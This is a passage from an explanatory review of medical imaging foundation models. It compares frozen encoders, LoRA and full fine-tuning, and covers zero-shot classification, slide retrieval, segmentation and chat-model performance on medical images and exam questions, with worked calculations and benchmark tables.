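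Some experiments support this view. Kumar and colleagues predicted mutations in the EGFR gene from the slides of 876 lung cancer patients. H-Optimus-0 had an AUROC of 0.774 when frozen and 0.849 with their fine-tuning method. The gain was smaller on patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas, from 0.830 to 0.855. Training took more than four days on one H100 GPU.

Tang and colleagues got around the memory limit by using a much smaller encoder, a ResNet-18 with 12 million weights that had been pretrained on everyday photographs. They trained it on sampled tiles, together with their new aggregator, and it graded prostate cancer with 78.3% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for the best aggregator on frozen UNI embeddings. Training for a breast cancer task took 9 hours on a consumer graphics card. On the same task, computing embeddings and training an aggregator took 8 hours with UNI and 29 with GigaPath.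 So an encoder can still be trained for the task, even though there isn't enough memory to train the largest ones on entire slides.

For tasks on single tiles, people probably freeze encoders because of scarce labels, habit and convenience rather than limited memory. Every tile in these tasks has its own label, so training can use small batches. Kumar and colleagues fit 75 tiles and the 1.1-billion-weight H-Optimus-0 in the memory of one GPU, and 75 tiles would be a usable batch.

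### Freezing as a design

The main argument for freezing an encoder is that many tasks can share its embeddings. Suppose a hospital wants ten predictions from every slide. With a frozen encoder, it computes the embeddings once and feeds them to ten aggregators, each under a megabyte. With ten fully fine-tuned copies of a 633-million-weight encoder, it would need to store about 25 gigabytes of weights and process every slide ten times. Tang and colleagues measured 25 seconds per slide for UNI and 83 for GigaPath, so ten passes would take about 4 minutes with UNI and 14 with GigaPath.

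Sharing also reduces the hardware that research needs. *Information-driven Fusion of Pathology Foundation Models for Enhanced Disease Characterization* (2025) combined the embeddings of five large tile encoders and ran every analysis on a single 48-gigabyte graphics card. A frozen encoder also stays the same when a hospital adds an eleventh task, so predictions for the first ten tasks don't change and don't need retesting.

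Pairing a frozen encoder with an aggregator fits what the 2021 report meant by a foundation, and the aggregators resemble the small specialist models that Moor and colleagues described. On this view, people are disappointed because they expect the frozen encoder to do the whole task.

A hospital that needs only one prediction gains little from sharing embeddings across tasks, and a new slide still has to pass through the whole encoder. *TAP-Path* (2026), which proposes removing parts of the encoder for each task, makes this point about models with 600 million weights. Adapters are one option between freezing and full fine-tuning. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* describes them as small trainable modules inserted into a frozen network, which let several tasks share the original weights. But adapters change the embeddings, so each task needs its own pass over the slide.

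Good scores with frozen features can also mislead. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) warns that linear probing on tidy benchmarks may hide weaknesses that appear with more varied clinical data.

### A test on dividing cells

*Beyond Classification* (Banerjee, Teimoury and colleagues, July 2026) directly compared frozen foundation models with a fully fine-tuned network at finding dividing cells, which pathologists count to judge how aggressive a tumour is. This task is hard for a frozen encoder because it requires locating individual cells, while pretraining mostly rewards good summaries of whole tiles.

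Banerjee and colleagues connected each of six pathology encoders, including UNI and Virchow2, to three standard detection networks. They trained only the detection network and a small connecting module. For comparison, they used the same three detectors with ResNet-50, an older and much smaller network trained on everyday photographs, once with all its weights fine-tuned and once with them frozen. The main dataset covered seven kinds of tumour image, and they used a separate set of 71 breast cancers for external testing.

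| Best F1 score | Main test set | Outside breast cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen pathology encoder (H-Optimus-0) | 0.772 | 0.735 |
| Fully fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 0.792 | 0.719 |
| Frozen ResNet-50 | 0.750 | 0.693 |

The frozen pathology encoder nearly matched the fine-tuned network on the main test set and slightly outperformed it on the external one. A frozen ResNet-50 did worse on both, which suggests that pretraining on tissue images helped. The results are good evidence that frozen embeddings can preserve fine spatial detail.

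This result is weaker evidence that freezing is more robust. The confidence intervals of the top two overlap on both test sets, and the 0.735 is the best of 18 frozen combinations, while the 0.719 is the best of three. On a measure that does not depend on a cutoff, the fine-tuned ResNet-50 came first on the outside breast cancers too. The detector also mattered a great deal. On the main test set, frozen UNI scored 0.706 with one detector and 0.451 with another.

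Banerjee and colleagues did not adapt any of the pathology encoders, so their study can't show whether freezing the weights limited their performance. They name LoRA as the obvious next experiment. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025), LoRA outperformed linear probing on the simpler task of classifying dividing cells.

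## Can the models do medical tasks without task-specific training?

A frozen encoder needs labelled cases and a new classifier for every task. Zero-shot use would remove both requirements. On chest X-rays, an image-text model performed almost as well as trained classifiers as early as 2022. Results on tissue slides are weaker, and some of the best-known evidence comes from a test that doesn't measure zero-shot performance. The best evidence for the strong version of the claim, that a new task needs only a description or a few examples, now comes from general-purpose chat models.

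### How a written phrase becomes a classifier

Suppose a pathologist wants CONCH to decide whether a breast tile shows carcinoma or normal tissue. Call the tile's embedding v and the embeddings of the two phrases t₁ and t₂. Software computes the cosine similarity between the tile and each phrase k:

sₖ = (v · tₖ) / (|v| |tₖ|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the magnitude of each list, so that only direction counts. The similarity is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A softmax then turns the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1:

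pₖ = exp(τsₖ) / Σⱼ exp(τsⱼ)

Here τ is a scale factor, which models of this type usually learn during pretraining.

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses three. The tile's embedding is (3, 4, 0), which has a magnitude of 5, as do the two phrase embeddings below.

| Phrase | Embedding | v · t | Similarity | Probability, τ = 1 | Probability, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
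| "invasive ductal carcinoma of the breast" | (4, 3, 0) | 24 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| "normal breast tissue" | (0, 3, 4) | 12 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.01 |

The carcinoma phrase ranks first with either scale factor, but its probability is 62% with one and 99% with the other. The probability therefore depends on a setting from pretraining as well as on the tile, and a hospital would need labelled cases to find out how often a prediction with 99% probability is correct.

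With two classes, this calculation has the same form as a linear probe. Scaling all three embeddings to a magnitude of 1 and subtracting the second phrase's embedding from the first's gives (0.8, 0, −0.8). The dot product of this vector and the tile's scaled embedding, (0.6, 0.8, 0), is 0.48, the difference between the two similarities. The zero-shot classifier's weights come from the wording of the two phrases, whereas a linear probe learns its weights from labelled tiles. A badly chosen phrase can therefore ruin the result even if the image embeddings separate the two kinds of tissue perfectly.

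Working with a whole slide takes one more step, and *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology diagnosis and analysis* describes two ways to do this. MI-Zero treats the slide as a collection of tiles, as an aggregator does, but compares the tiles with text, so it needs no labelled slides. TITAN's developers instead aligned its whole-slide embeddings with pathology reports.

### Chest X-rays

Radiology suits this method well because radiologists write reports on the images they read. In *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images*, Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022) trained a model called CheXzero on 377,110 chest X-rays and their reports. They started from CLIP's weights and trained the model to match each X-ray with the part of its report that sums up the radiologist's findings.

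An X-ray can show several conditions at once, but a softmax across all of them would make the probability of one condition fall as another's rose. Tiu and colleagues instead compared two phrases for each condition, such as "consolidation" (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and "no consolidation".

The test of CheXzero covered five conditions in 500 X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford collection. CheXzero had been trained on X-rays from elsewhere, while the models it was compared with had been trained on CheXpert's labels.

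| Model | Share of CheXpert's training labels used | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DAM, the best trained classifier | 100% | 0.931 |
| DenseNet-121, a standard trained classifier | 100% | 0.902 |
| CheXzero | 0% | 0.889 |
| MoCo-CXR, pretrained and then trained on labels | 100% | 0.884 |
| ConVIRT, pretrained and then trained on labels | 10% | 0.881 |
| ConVIRT | 1% | 0.870 |

CheXzero scored 0.042 below the best trained classifier and 0.013 below the standard one. It scored higher than ConVIRT trained on 1% of the labels, which for CheXpert is still 2,243 labels. Tiu and colleagues also compared CheXzero with three radiologists. Averaged over the five conditions, its Matthews correlation coefficient was 0.523 and the radiologists' was 0.530, a difference that was not statistically significant.

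A second test, on 39,053 X-rays from the Spanish collection PadChest, compared CheXzero with CheXNet, a classifier trained on PadChest's labels. CheXzero had the higher AUROC on three of eight categories, including fluid in the lung tissue (0.961 against 0.939). It scored lower on the other five, with the largest gaps for "no finding" (0.755 against 0.871) and pneumothorax, a collapsed lung (0.766 against 0.873). CheXzero shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which may partly explain the pneumothorax result, because a pneumothorax may show up only as a thin line.

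A user can describe any finding to CheXzero, but the resulting classifier may not be accurate enough to use. Of the 57 PadChest findings with more than 50 examples each, CheXzero reached an AUROC of at least 0.7 on 38, including 6 on which it reached at least 0.9. It scored below 0.7 on the other 19, a third of the total.

CheXzero's training involved a great deal of expert work, since radiologists had written all of the reports, and the reports named conditions like those in the test. Tiu and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't be expected to detect a condition the reports never mention, and that it may do worse if the user's term differs from the one radiologists use. The result is therefore strong evidence that ordinary reports can replace purpose-made labels, but weaker evidence that a model can take on a task new to it.

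The study did use some labels. The team checked the model against a labelled validation set after every 1,000 batches of training and averaged the ten best versions. Averaging raised the AUROC to 0.889, from 0.878 for the best single version. The team also used the validation set to choose a cutoff for each condition, so the comparison with radiologists depends on those labels. Under Bommasani and colleagues' accounting, the labels count among the resources used for adaptation.

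Not every image-text model can do this. The earlier model GLoRIA had a zero-shot AUROC of 0.534 on the same 500 X-rays, barely better than guessing. *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging* (Muneer, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a review of more recent work, describes zero-shot classification of chest X-rays as potentially highly accurate but says that performance often drops significantly on data from outside sources.

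### Tissue slides

Pathology is a broader subject for an image-text model than chest X-rays, the only type of image CheXzero was trained on. CONCH was trained on about three times as many image-text pairs as CheXzero, but it has to cover tissue from many organs, and a single organ can have a dozen named tumour types.

*AI in Histopathology Explorer for comprehensive analysis of the evolving AI landscape* (Ma, Jamdade and colleagues, 2025) compiles published results for foundation models including CONCH, PLIP and BiomedCLIP. Average zero-shot performance ranged from 52.7% to 73.2%. After task-specific training, the models averaged more than 90% on the types of task they did best, such as those with only two possible answers.

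The gap is large, but it does not measure how much accuracy a laboratory loses by skipping training, because the averages combine different models, datasets and metrics. A score of 60% that would be poor with two possible answers is impressive with 30. Ma and colleagues reasonably conclude that fine-tuning is important, but only a comparison on the same slides could show how much it adds.

*From Algorithms to Assets*, a review of AI in drug discovery, credits CONCH with the best results on 14 benchmarks but lists poor zero-shot performance on rare diseases and on tasks with many classes as weaknesses. Both are to be expected because CONCH gets its zero-shot classifier from text. A rare disease appears in few captions, so the text encoder has little data for learning how to embed its name. When there are many classes, some of their descriptions may differ by only a word or two, and the embeddings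 can be more alike than the tissue types they describe. The review also warns that some test images may have been in CONCH's training data, which would inflate its scores.

Newer models learn from whole slides. According to *Multi-Modal Foundation Models for Computational Pathology* (2025), TITAN's training data included 423,000 captioned image regions and 183,000 slides with pathology reports. PRISM's developers used 587,000 slides from 195,000 specimens. Pathology reports could serve as training text for such models, as radiology reports did for CheXzero. Research on image search provides the most direct comparison of TITAN with a trained model on the same slides.

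### Searching an archive for similar slides

Software can help a pathologist with a puzzling slide by finding earlier patients whose tissue looks the same. It does this by comparing embeddings, without text and without training a classifier. Alfasly, Alabtah and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Zero-Shot Whole Slide Image Retrieval in Histopathology Using Embeddings of Foundation Models*, using 11,444 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas that covered 23 organs and 117 cancer subtypes. Critics of pathology foundation models often cite the result, and one of them, Tizhoosh, is a co-author.

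The team used a search engine called Yottixel, which Tizhoosh helped to develop. It sorts a slide's tissue into nine groups by colour and picks 2% of the tiles, spread across each group. An encoder computes an embedding for each selected tile, which Yottixel reduces to a barcode of zeros and ones. The distance between two tiles is the number of positions at which their barcodes differ.

To compare two slides, Yottixel finds the smallest distance from each tile of the first slide to any tile of the second, then takes the median of these distances. If three tiles have smallest distances of 2, 5 and 9, the distance between the slides is 5. Yottixel then gives the query slide the most common diagnosis among the five closest slides.

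The score was macro F1, which computes F1 for each subtype separately and then takes a plain average, so a subtype with four patients counts as much as one with 400. Averaged over the organs, UNI scored 42%, GigaPath 41% and Virchow 40%. DenseNet, a small network trained on everyday photographs, scored 27%. The journal version, *Validation of histopathology foundation models through whole slide image retrieval* (2025), gives the same figures for these four. The average hides wide differences between organs:

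| Organ | Number of subtypes | Patients with the rarest subtype | UNI's F1, five closest slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 4 | 13 | 0.76 |
| Bladder | 2 | 66 | 0.70 |
| Prostate | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Liver | 3 | 4 | 0.33 |
| Breast | 9 | 6 | 0.31 |
| Lungs | 12 | 4 | 0.20 |

The prostate score shows how much the rare subtypes matter. The archive has 399 patients with one subtype and 4 with the other. A program that always chose the common subtype would be right for 99% of patients, but its average F1 would be 0.50, because it would score almost 1 on the common subtype and 0 on the rare one. Every encoder in the study scored exactly 0.50. In the liver, where 350 of 360 patients have the same subtype, always choosing that subtype would score 0.33, and every encoder scored 0.33.

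If a subtype has four patients, a query from one of them can match at most three others, and the search would need to place two or three of those among the five closest slides. This test is harsh but relevant, because a pathologist is more likely to need help with a rare tumour than with a common one.

Some categories are also hard to separate in principle. The stomach slides include "adenocarcinoma, NOS" (not otherwise specified) alongside more specific types. A search that matches a specific type with similar tissue labeled NOS counts as wrong, even if the pathologist just didn't record the type.

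Tizhoosh later called the accuracy far too low for clinical relevance. He gave the highest kidney score for the single closest slide as about 68%, but the 2024 tables list 82% for UNI. Alfasly and colleagues were more cautious, writing that the models were designed to analyse tiles, that Yottixel's way of comparing slides may have affected the scores, and that the study was not a definitive assessment of the models' value.

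### Why search is a different test

A low search score for UNI, Virchow or GigaPath's tile encoder means that slides with the same diagnosis often don't lie closest together in the embedding space. It doesn't measure whether these models can follow written instructions, because they take only images.

The search needs no training, but it also relies on labels, because it takes the proposed diagnosis from an archive in which every slide already has a diagnosis. To identify a new tumour type, a hospital must first collect examples of it, whereas CONCH needs only a phrase naming it.

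An encoder can be mediocre at search but good as a frozen feature extractor, because search can fail even when the embedding contains the relevant information. A plain distance gives every entry in the embedding equal importance. If many entries reflect staining or the organ's ordinary tissue, two slides can be close together for reasons unrelated to the tumour. A trained classifier can give those entries weights near zero. Yottixel's barcodes also discard the size of each entry, which a linear probe can use.

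Image-text models have had trouble with search too. *When is a Foundation Model a Foundation Model* (Alfasly, Nejat and colleagues, 2023) used the Yottixel search engine to match patients with breast, liver, skin and bowel conditions. The average F1 was 60% for PLIP, 59% for BiomedCLIP and 55% for the original CLIP. Two smaller networks trained on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, KimiaNet and DinoSSLPath, both averaged 65%. PLIP's training on Twitter images had improved on CLIP, but the smaller networks trained on clinical slides still did better. The test used only the image half of PLIP, so it is weak evidence of how well PLIP matches images with phrases.

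In April 2026, Tizhoosh's laboratory published *Validation of Whole-Slide Foundation Models for Image Retrieval in TCGA Data* (Lei, Esmaeilkhani and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison that included newer models and a trained one. The team ran ten search methods on 9,387 slides covering 17 organs and 60 diagnoses. For each query, they excluded the query patient's other slides from the archive.

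| Method | F1, closest slide | F1, three closest slides |
|---|---|---|
| TITAN, no training for the task | 0.689 | 0.689 |
| Attention aggregator trained on labelled slides | 0.667 | 0.687 |
| Yottixel with CONCH v1.5, all tiles | 0.656 | 0.674 |
| Yottixel with CONCH v1.5, 5% of tiles | 0.618 | 0.630 |
| PRISM, no training for the task | 0.632 | 0.643 |
| GigaPath, no training for the task | 0.590 | 0.583 |

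TITAN did at least as well as the trained aggregator, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. This is the best evidence here that a slide-level model without task-specific training can match one with it. But the trained aggregator was also tested through search, and a classifier trained to output the diagnosis directly might have done better than both.

The later study had about half as many categories, so the rise from 42% to 69% shouldn't be read as two years of progress. GigaPath's whole-slide version was in both studies, and its F1 for the closest slide rose from 43% in the first to 59% in the second. The easier set of categories probably accounts for much of that increase.

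Scores still varied widely between organs. TITAN scored 1.00 on the pancreas, 0.92 on the kidneys, 0.45 on the brain and 0.41 on the thymus, a gland in the chest. On several diagnoses, every method scored zero. Lei and colleagues point out that errors were common in organs where expert pathologists also disagree, and suggest that relying on tissue images alone may limit accuracy. That can't fully explain TITAN's score on the thymus, because the trained aggregator reached 0.51 there. The images contained usable information that was missed when TITAN's embeddings were compared by a simple distance.

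### Outlining organs and tumours

Radiologists often need to outline a structure in an image, for example to measure a tumour or plan radiotherapy. In zero-shot use for this task, called segmentation, the user clicks on a structure or draws a box around it, and the model outlines it. Meta's Segment Anything Model, released in 2023, made this approach popular. It was trained on 11 million ordinary images with more than a billion outlines.

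The usual score is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true areas, divided by the sum of the two areas. If each area contains 100 pixels and they share 80, the score is 160/200, or 0.8.

Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalist Vision Foundation Models for Medical Imaging*, tested Segment Anything on nine medical datasets. Its Dice scores were generally 0.1 to 0.4 below those of the best specialist models, and 0.65 below in the worst case. It did relatively well on skin photographs and on video from inside the body, which resemble the ordinary colour photographs in its training data. It failed to outline retinal blood vessels, even when the researchers placed extra clicks by hand. It couldn't outline tree branches either, so the unfamiliarity of medical images was only part of the problem.

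The researchers got even these scores by placing each click at the centre of the true outline, which a real user would not have. Segment Anything also doesn't identify what it outlines, so the user has to find the tumour before the model can trace it. Fine-tuning part of the model on just 20 images of retinal vessels at least tripled its Dice scores on vessels.

Developers responded by training similar models on medical images. MedSAM is a version of Segment Anything retrained on more than a million annotated images, including CT, MRI and ultrasound. Muneer and colleagues report that it can outline many structures without retraining for each organ, but has trouble with fine detail and needs well-placed prompts. SAM-Med3D extends the method to three-dimensional scans, so a user can mark a few points instead of clicking on every slice. MedSegX, trained on a database covering 39 organs and 10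 types of imaging, achieved the best results to date both on data like its training data and on new patient groups.

These segmentation models are trained on a very large number of structures that experts have already outlined, so a hospital may not need its own labels to outline a liver. Segmentation therefore illustrates how one broadly trained model can replace many narrow ones, but it is a poor example of learning from unlabelled data.

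MedCLIP-SAMv2 comes closer to the strong reading, because it takes a written description instead of a click. It uses BiomedCLIP to find the region that matches the description and Segment Anything to outline it. It outperformed earlier zero-shot methods, but according to Muneer and colleagues, fully trained specialist models such as nnU-Net still have consistently higher Dice scores on tests including breast ultrasound and brain MRI. Progress has been faster with microscope images of cells. CellSAM, which adds a cell detector to Segment Anything, outlines mammalian cells, yeast and bacteria about as well as people do.

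### Chat models and written medical questions

Chat models are much closer than image-text encoders to what Moor and colleagues predicted, because a user can fully describe a task to them. The first strong evidence came from text-based exam questions.

In 2023, many researchers assumed that a language model needed medical training to match a specialist one. Google had fine-tuned Med-PaLM 2 on medical questions, and it held leading scores. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, tried to beat it with GPT-4, whose weights they left unchanged. Their method, Medprompt, has three parts:

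1. For each new question, software uses embeddings to find the most similar questions in a training set and adds them to the prompt as examples.
2. GPT-4 writes the step-by-step reasoning that accompanies each example, working from the question and its correct answer. Med-PaLM 2 had used examples written by experts.
3. GPT-4 answers the new question several times with the answer options in a different order, and the most consistent answer wins.

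GPT-4 with Medprompt had the best results to date on all nine datasets in the comparison. It was the first system to score above 90% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and made 27% fewer errors than the best specialist model. To avoid tailoring the prompt to the test, Nori and colleagues set aside 20% of each dataset until the end. GPT-4 did slightly better on those questions than on the rest.

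Medprompt showed that a general model, GPT-4, could outperform a specialist one without retraining. But it drew on a large set of questions with known answers, so it was not zero-shot. A hospital using it for a new task would also need such a set, although it could skip the training. The questions were also multiple-choice and contained all the relevant facts, so GPT-4 never had to find anything in an image.

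### Chat models and medical images

Images were much harder for the chat models of that period. In Ferber and colleagues' test, GPT-4V did poorly at recognising bowel tumours without examples. GPT-4 correctly diagnosed 38.4% of 422 eye cases that combined images with text, according to *Comparative Analysis of General-Purpose vs. Domain-Specific Multimodal Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (Nouyed, Al-Mamun and colleagues, 2026).

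Nouyed and colleagues tested newer chat models on 516 photographs of the retina, 348 of which showed diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage caused by diabetes. They gave the models a short, plain instruction and no examples. For comparison, they trained classifiers on top of MedSigLIP, an encoder for many kinds of medical image, and EyeCLIP, an encoder that specialises in eyes. Each time, they trained on about 464 labelled photographs and tested on the rest. They then repeated the test on photographs from a second collection.

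| Model | How the team used it | Accuracy, first collection | Accuracy, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Zero-shot | 88.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Zero-shot | 77.9% | 61.0% |
| Pixtral-Large | Zero-shot | 70.7% | 54.8% |
| MedGemma-1.5, a medical chat model | Zero-shot | 88.2% | 81.2% |
| MedSigLIP | Fine-tuned | 94.8% | 80.2% |
| MedSigLIP | Linear probe | 94.4% | 83.7% |
| EyeCLIP | Fine-tuned | 85.8% | 72.8% |
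| EyeCLIP | Linear probe | 88.2% | 55.4% |

On the first collection, Gemini 3 Flash matched the specialist eye model without any labelled examples. It also outscored RETFound, another eye model, which reached 77.1% with fine-tuning and 86.8% with a linear probe. Google did not build Gemini for eye disease, and the instruction was simple, so this result is close to what the strong reading describes. The best trained classifier still scored about six percentage points higher and made fewer than half as many errors.

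The lower scores are less impressive than they look, because two-thirds of the photographs showed retinopathy and a program that always answered "retinopathy" would be right 67.4% of the time. Pixtral-Large scored only slightly higher than that. On the second collection, the team tested the chat models on a sample with the same proportions, and both GPT-5.2 and Pixtral-Large scored below 67.4%. The team tested the trained classifiers on all 1,600 photographs in that collection, so the last column allows only a rough comparison between the two groups.

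GPT-5.2 was far more likely to miss a diseased eye than to misclassify a healthy one. It correctly cleared 99.6% of healthy eyes in the first collection, but that figure and its overall accuracy imply that it missed about a third of the diseased ones, which would be a serious fault in a screening programme. With a trained classifier, a hospital could lower the cutoff to catch more disease. It could not do this with the chat models, because they gave only an answer, without a probability. Five labelled examples in the prompt raised GPT-5.2's sensitivity by 6.3 percentage points. Examples had mixed effects on Gemini 3 Flash, whose accuracy fell by 3.4 points on the first collection and rose by 1.6 on the second.

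The study has other limits. It tested only whether the models could detect retinopathy, while an eye clinic also needs to know how severe it is. The first collection is public, so its photographs could have been in the chat models' training data. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may do better.

Tissue slides are still difficult for chat models, at least the ones researchers have compared directly with pathologists. In Lems and colleagues' test, GPT-5 tended to miss abnormal growths, much as GPT-5.2 missed diseased eyes.

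## Does fine-tuning pathology models work?

In *Beyond the Failures*, under the heading "Because Fine-Tuning Does Not Work", Tizhoosh argues that laboratories keep their encoders frozen because full fine-tuning "frequently degrades accuracy relative to linear probing". Tizhoosh blames overfitting and catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned in pretraining while it learns a new task. If this is right, better hardware won't help, and pathology models may be harder to adapt than hoped.

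Neither of the two studies the passage cites seems to have fine-tuned a pathology foundation model. Other researchers have, and their results were mixed for full fine-tuning and mostly good for LoRA.

### Checking the two citations

*Foundation Models – A Panacea for Artificial Intelligence in Pathology?* (Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues, 2025) compared two foundation models with a network trained end to end, encoder and aggregator together, to diagnose and grade prostate cancer. Its abstract doesn't mention fine-tuning the foundation models. *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (Ji, Zelic and colleagues, 2026), which Mulliqi co-authored, made the same kind of comparison on old Swedish biopsies. It reports using UNI and Virchow2 as frozen feature extractors and refers readers to the 2025 paper for the method. *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer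 diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry* describes what appears to be the same pipeline, also with frozen encoders.

Apparently only the prostate network's encoder had its weights changed, and that network matched or beat the foundation models once it had enough labelled data. If anything, the study favours training all the weights, though this evidence comes from the prostate network rather than a foundation model.

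Tizhoosh's other citation is garbled. He lists it as "J. Liang et al.," *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, 9:1516, but it is almost certainly the benchmark by Neidlinger and colleagues, which has a nearly identical title, appeared in the same journal, and has an identifier ending in 01516-3. Neidlinger and colleagues trained 2,945 aggregators on saved embeddings and never changed an encoder's weights, so their results can't show that fine-tuning makes an encoder worse.

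The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* offers some support for a weaker version of the claim. It reports that full fine-tuning can do worse than linear probing when the pretrained embeddings are already very informative, or when the new images differ greatly from those used in pretraining.

### How full fine-tuning can fail

Overfitting is the most familiar danger. If a laboratory retrains all 632 million weights of Virchow2 on 500 labelled slides, the labels are too few to constrain the weights, and the network may learn a coincidental pattern in those slides. Neidlinger and colleagues found pen marks on 90% of the slides they sampled from one collection, and the attention maps for several encoders sometimes highlighted the ink. The marks did no harm there because they were equally common in every class. But if pathologists had marked mostly tumours, a network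 could have learned to identify tumours by the ink.

Catastrophic forgetting matters only if the lost ability was useful. A network that grades prostate cancer can lose its ability to recognize skin without harm, but it still has to recognize prostate tissue stained by other laboratories. It may have learned to do that from many hospitals' slides in pretraining, and it can't relearn it from one hospital's slides.

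In 2022, Ananya Kumar and colleagues at Stanford described a subtler problem, the distortion of pretrained features. (They are not the Kumar and colleagues who fine-tuned encoders on a single GPU.) Full fine-tuning usually begins with a good encoder and a new classifier whose weights are random. For a tile with embedding z, the gradient that passes back into the encoder is

∂L/∂z = (p − y)w

Here L is the training loss, p is the predicted probability of tumour, y is 1 for a tumour tile and 0 for a healthy one, and w holds the classifier's weights. Because w starts out random, the first updates move the embedding in a random direction. These updates are also large, because early predictions are poor. For example, if p is 0.5 for a tumour tile, p − y is −0.5.

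During fine-tuning, the encoder and the classifier adjust to each other on the training tiles. Tiles from another hospital may contain patterns that the training tiles lack, and fine-tuning may hardly change how the encoder embeds those patterns. The classifier has adapted to the embeddings that did change, so it can misclassify these tiles. Accuracy can therefore rise on tiles like those used in training while it falls on others.

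Kumar and colleagues addressed this by training a linear probe first and then starting full fine-tuning from that trained classifier, which takes little extra compute. If the probe already gives the tumour tile a probability of 0.95, the error p − y is only −0.05, and the classifier's weights w already point in a direction that separates tumour from healthy tissue. Fine-tuning then changes the encoder less.

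### How LoRA limits the changes

LoRA restricts how far training can move the encoder. Most of a transformer's weights sit in large matrices. A layer multiplies its input x by one such matrix, W, and LoRA adds a second term:

h = Wx + γBAx

The output is h, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only A and B, so the adapted matrix is W + γBA.

Suppose W has 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns, so it contains 1,638,400 numbers. At rank 8, A has 8 rows and 1,280 columns, and B has 1,280 rows and 8 columns. A reduces the 1,280 input numbers to 8, and B expands those 8 back to 1,280. Together, A and B contain 20,480 trainable numbers, or 1.25% as many as W.

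The product BA is the same size as W, so it can change every entry, but not independently. At rank 1, for example, if B is the column (1, 2) and A is the row (3, 5), the rows of BA are (3, 5) and (6, 10). One row will always be a multiple of the other, whatever the values of A and B. A higher rank loosens this restriction but adds more numbers to train.

Training starts with B set to zero, so at first the adapted encoder produces the same embeddings as the original. After training, software can add γBA to W permanently, which leaves the encoder's size and speed unchanged. *TAP-Path* removes layers to reduce the compute needed to run the encoder, which LoRA doesn't do. Its pruned version of Virchow2 kept 24 of the 32 layers and classified 32 types of cancer with 88.0% accuracy, compared with 86.9% for the full encoder.

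### Dividing cells

*Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* provides some of the most detailed evidence for LoRA. Ammeling, Ganz and colleagues trained models to tell dividing cells from cells that only look as if they are dividing. They used one dataset of 72,845 labelled cells from one type of canine skin tumour and another of 20,552 from five types of human and canine tumour. They adapted six pathology encoders with 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% of the training data and repeated each experiment five times.

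With all the skin tumour training data, linear probes on the pathology encoders had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.85, and LoRA-tuned encoders had 0.84 to 0.88. With 10% of the data, roughly 5,000 cells, the LoRA-tuned encoders came close to their full-data scores. In results pooled across all the encoders, LoRA did significantly better than linear probing at every data size.

However, a ResNet-50 pretrained on everyday photographs and then fully fine-tuned scored 0.87, higher than every linear probe. Only Virchow2 and H-Optimus-0 with LoRA scored higher. A laboratory with this many labelled cells would therefore have done better fine-tuning a much older and smaller network than using the best frozen pathology encoder.

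The team then trained each model on one tumour type and tested it on the same type and on the other four. These are the average AUROCs:

| Encoder | Linear probe, same type | Linear probe, other types | Adapted encoder, same type | Adapted encoder, other types | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.76 | LoRA |
| UNI | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.80 | LoRA |
| GigaPath | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.85 | LoRA |
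| Virchow2 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.87 | LoRA |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.88 | LoRA |
| ResNet-50 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.74 | Full fine-tuning |

On new tumour types, the linear probe on H-Optimus-0 and the fully fine-tuned ResNet-50 each lost 0.13, while the LoRA version of H-Optimus-0 lost only 0.02. The LoRA versions did much better than the linear probes on these tumours, which suggests that changing the encoder's weights did not destroy what it learned in pretraining.

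LoRA may not account for all of the improvement over linear probes. During LoRA training and full fine-tuning, the team randomly recoloured, blurred and rotated the tiles, which teaches a model to ignore such differences, but they trained the linear probes on embeddings of unaltered tiles. A fairer comparison would use altered tiles for the probes too. In the full-data results, the published scores for the models without LoRA are nearly identical on the two datasets, which suggests a copying error. The experiment on new tumour types is separate, and the ResNet-50 outscored every linear probe there too.

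LoRA was also less consistent than linear probing. On the skin tumour, the original Virchow averaged 0.84 with either method, but the standard deviation across the five repeats was 0.09 with LoRA and less than 0.005 with linear probing, so at least one LoRA run must have performed badly. Tizhoosh's complaint about instability therefore has some basis, even for LoRA, which changes few weights.

Banerjee, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Vision Foundation Models for Atypical vs. Normal Mitosis*, tried a harder task. Their models had to decide whether a dividing cell was dividing normally, a question on which three experts agreed unanimously for only 78% of the cells. The team had fewer than 3,000 labelled breast cancer cells for training and validation. They adapted seven pathology encoders and, for comparison, fully fine-tuned three networks pretrained on everyday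 photographs. The table gives the range of balanced accuracy for each group:

| Test cells | Linear probes | LoRA | Fully fine-tuned photograph models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, same collection | 0.59–0.63 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.75–0.81 |
| Breast cancer, new collection | 0.59–0.65 | 0.70–0.77 | 0.73–0.78 |
| Six other tumour types | 0.55–0.60 | 0.65–0.77 | 0.70–0.77 |

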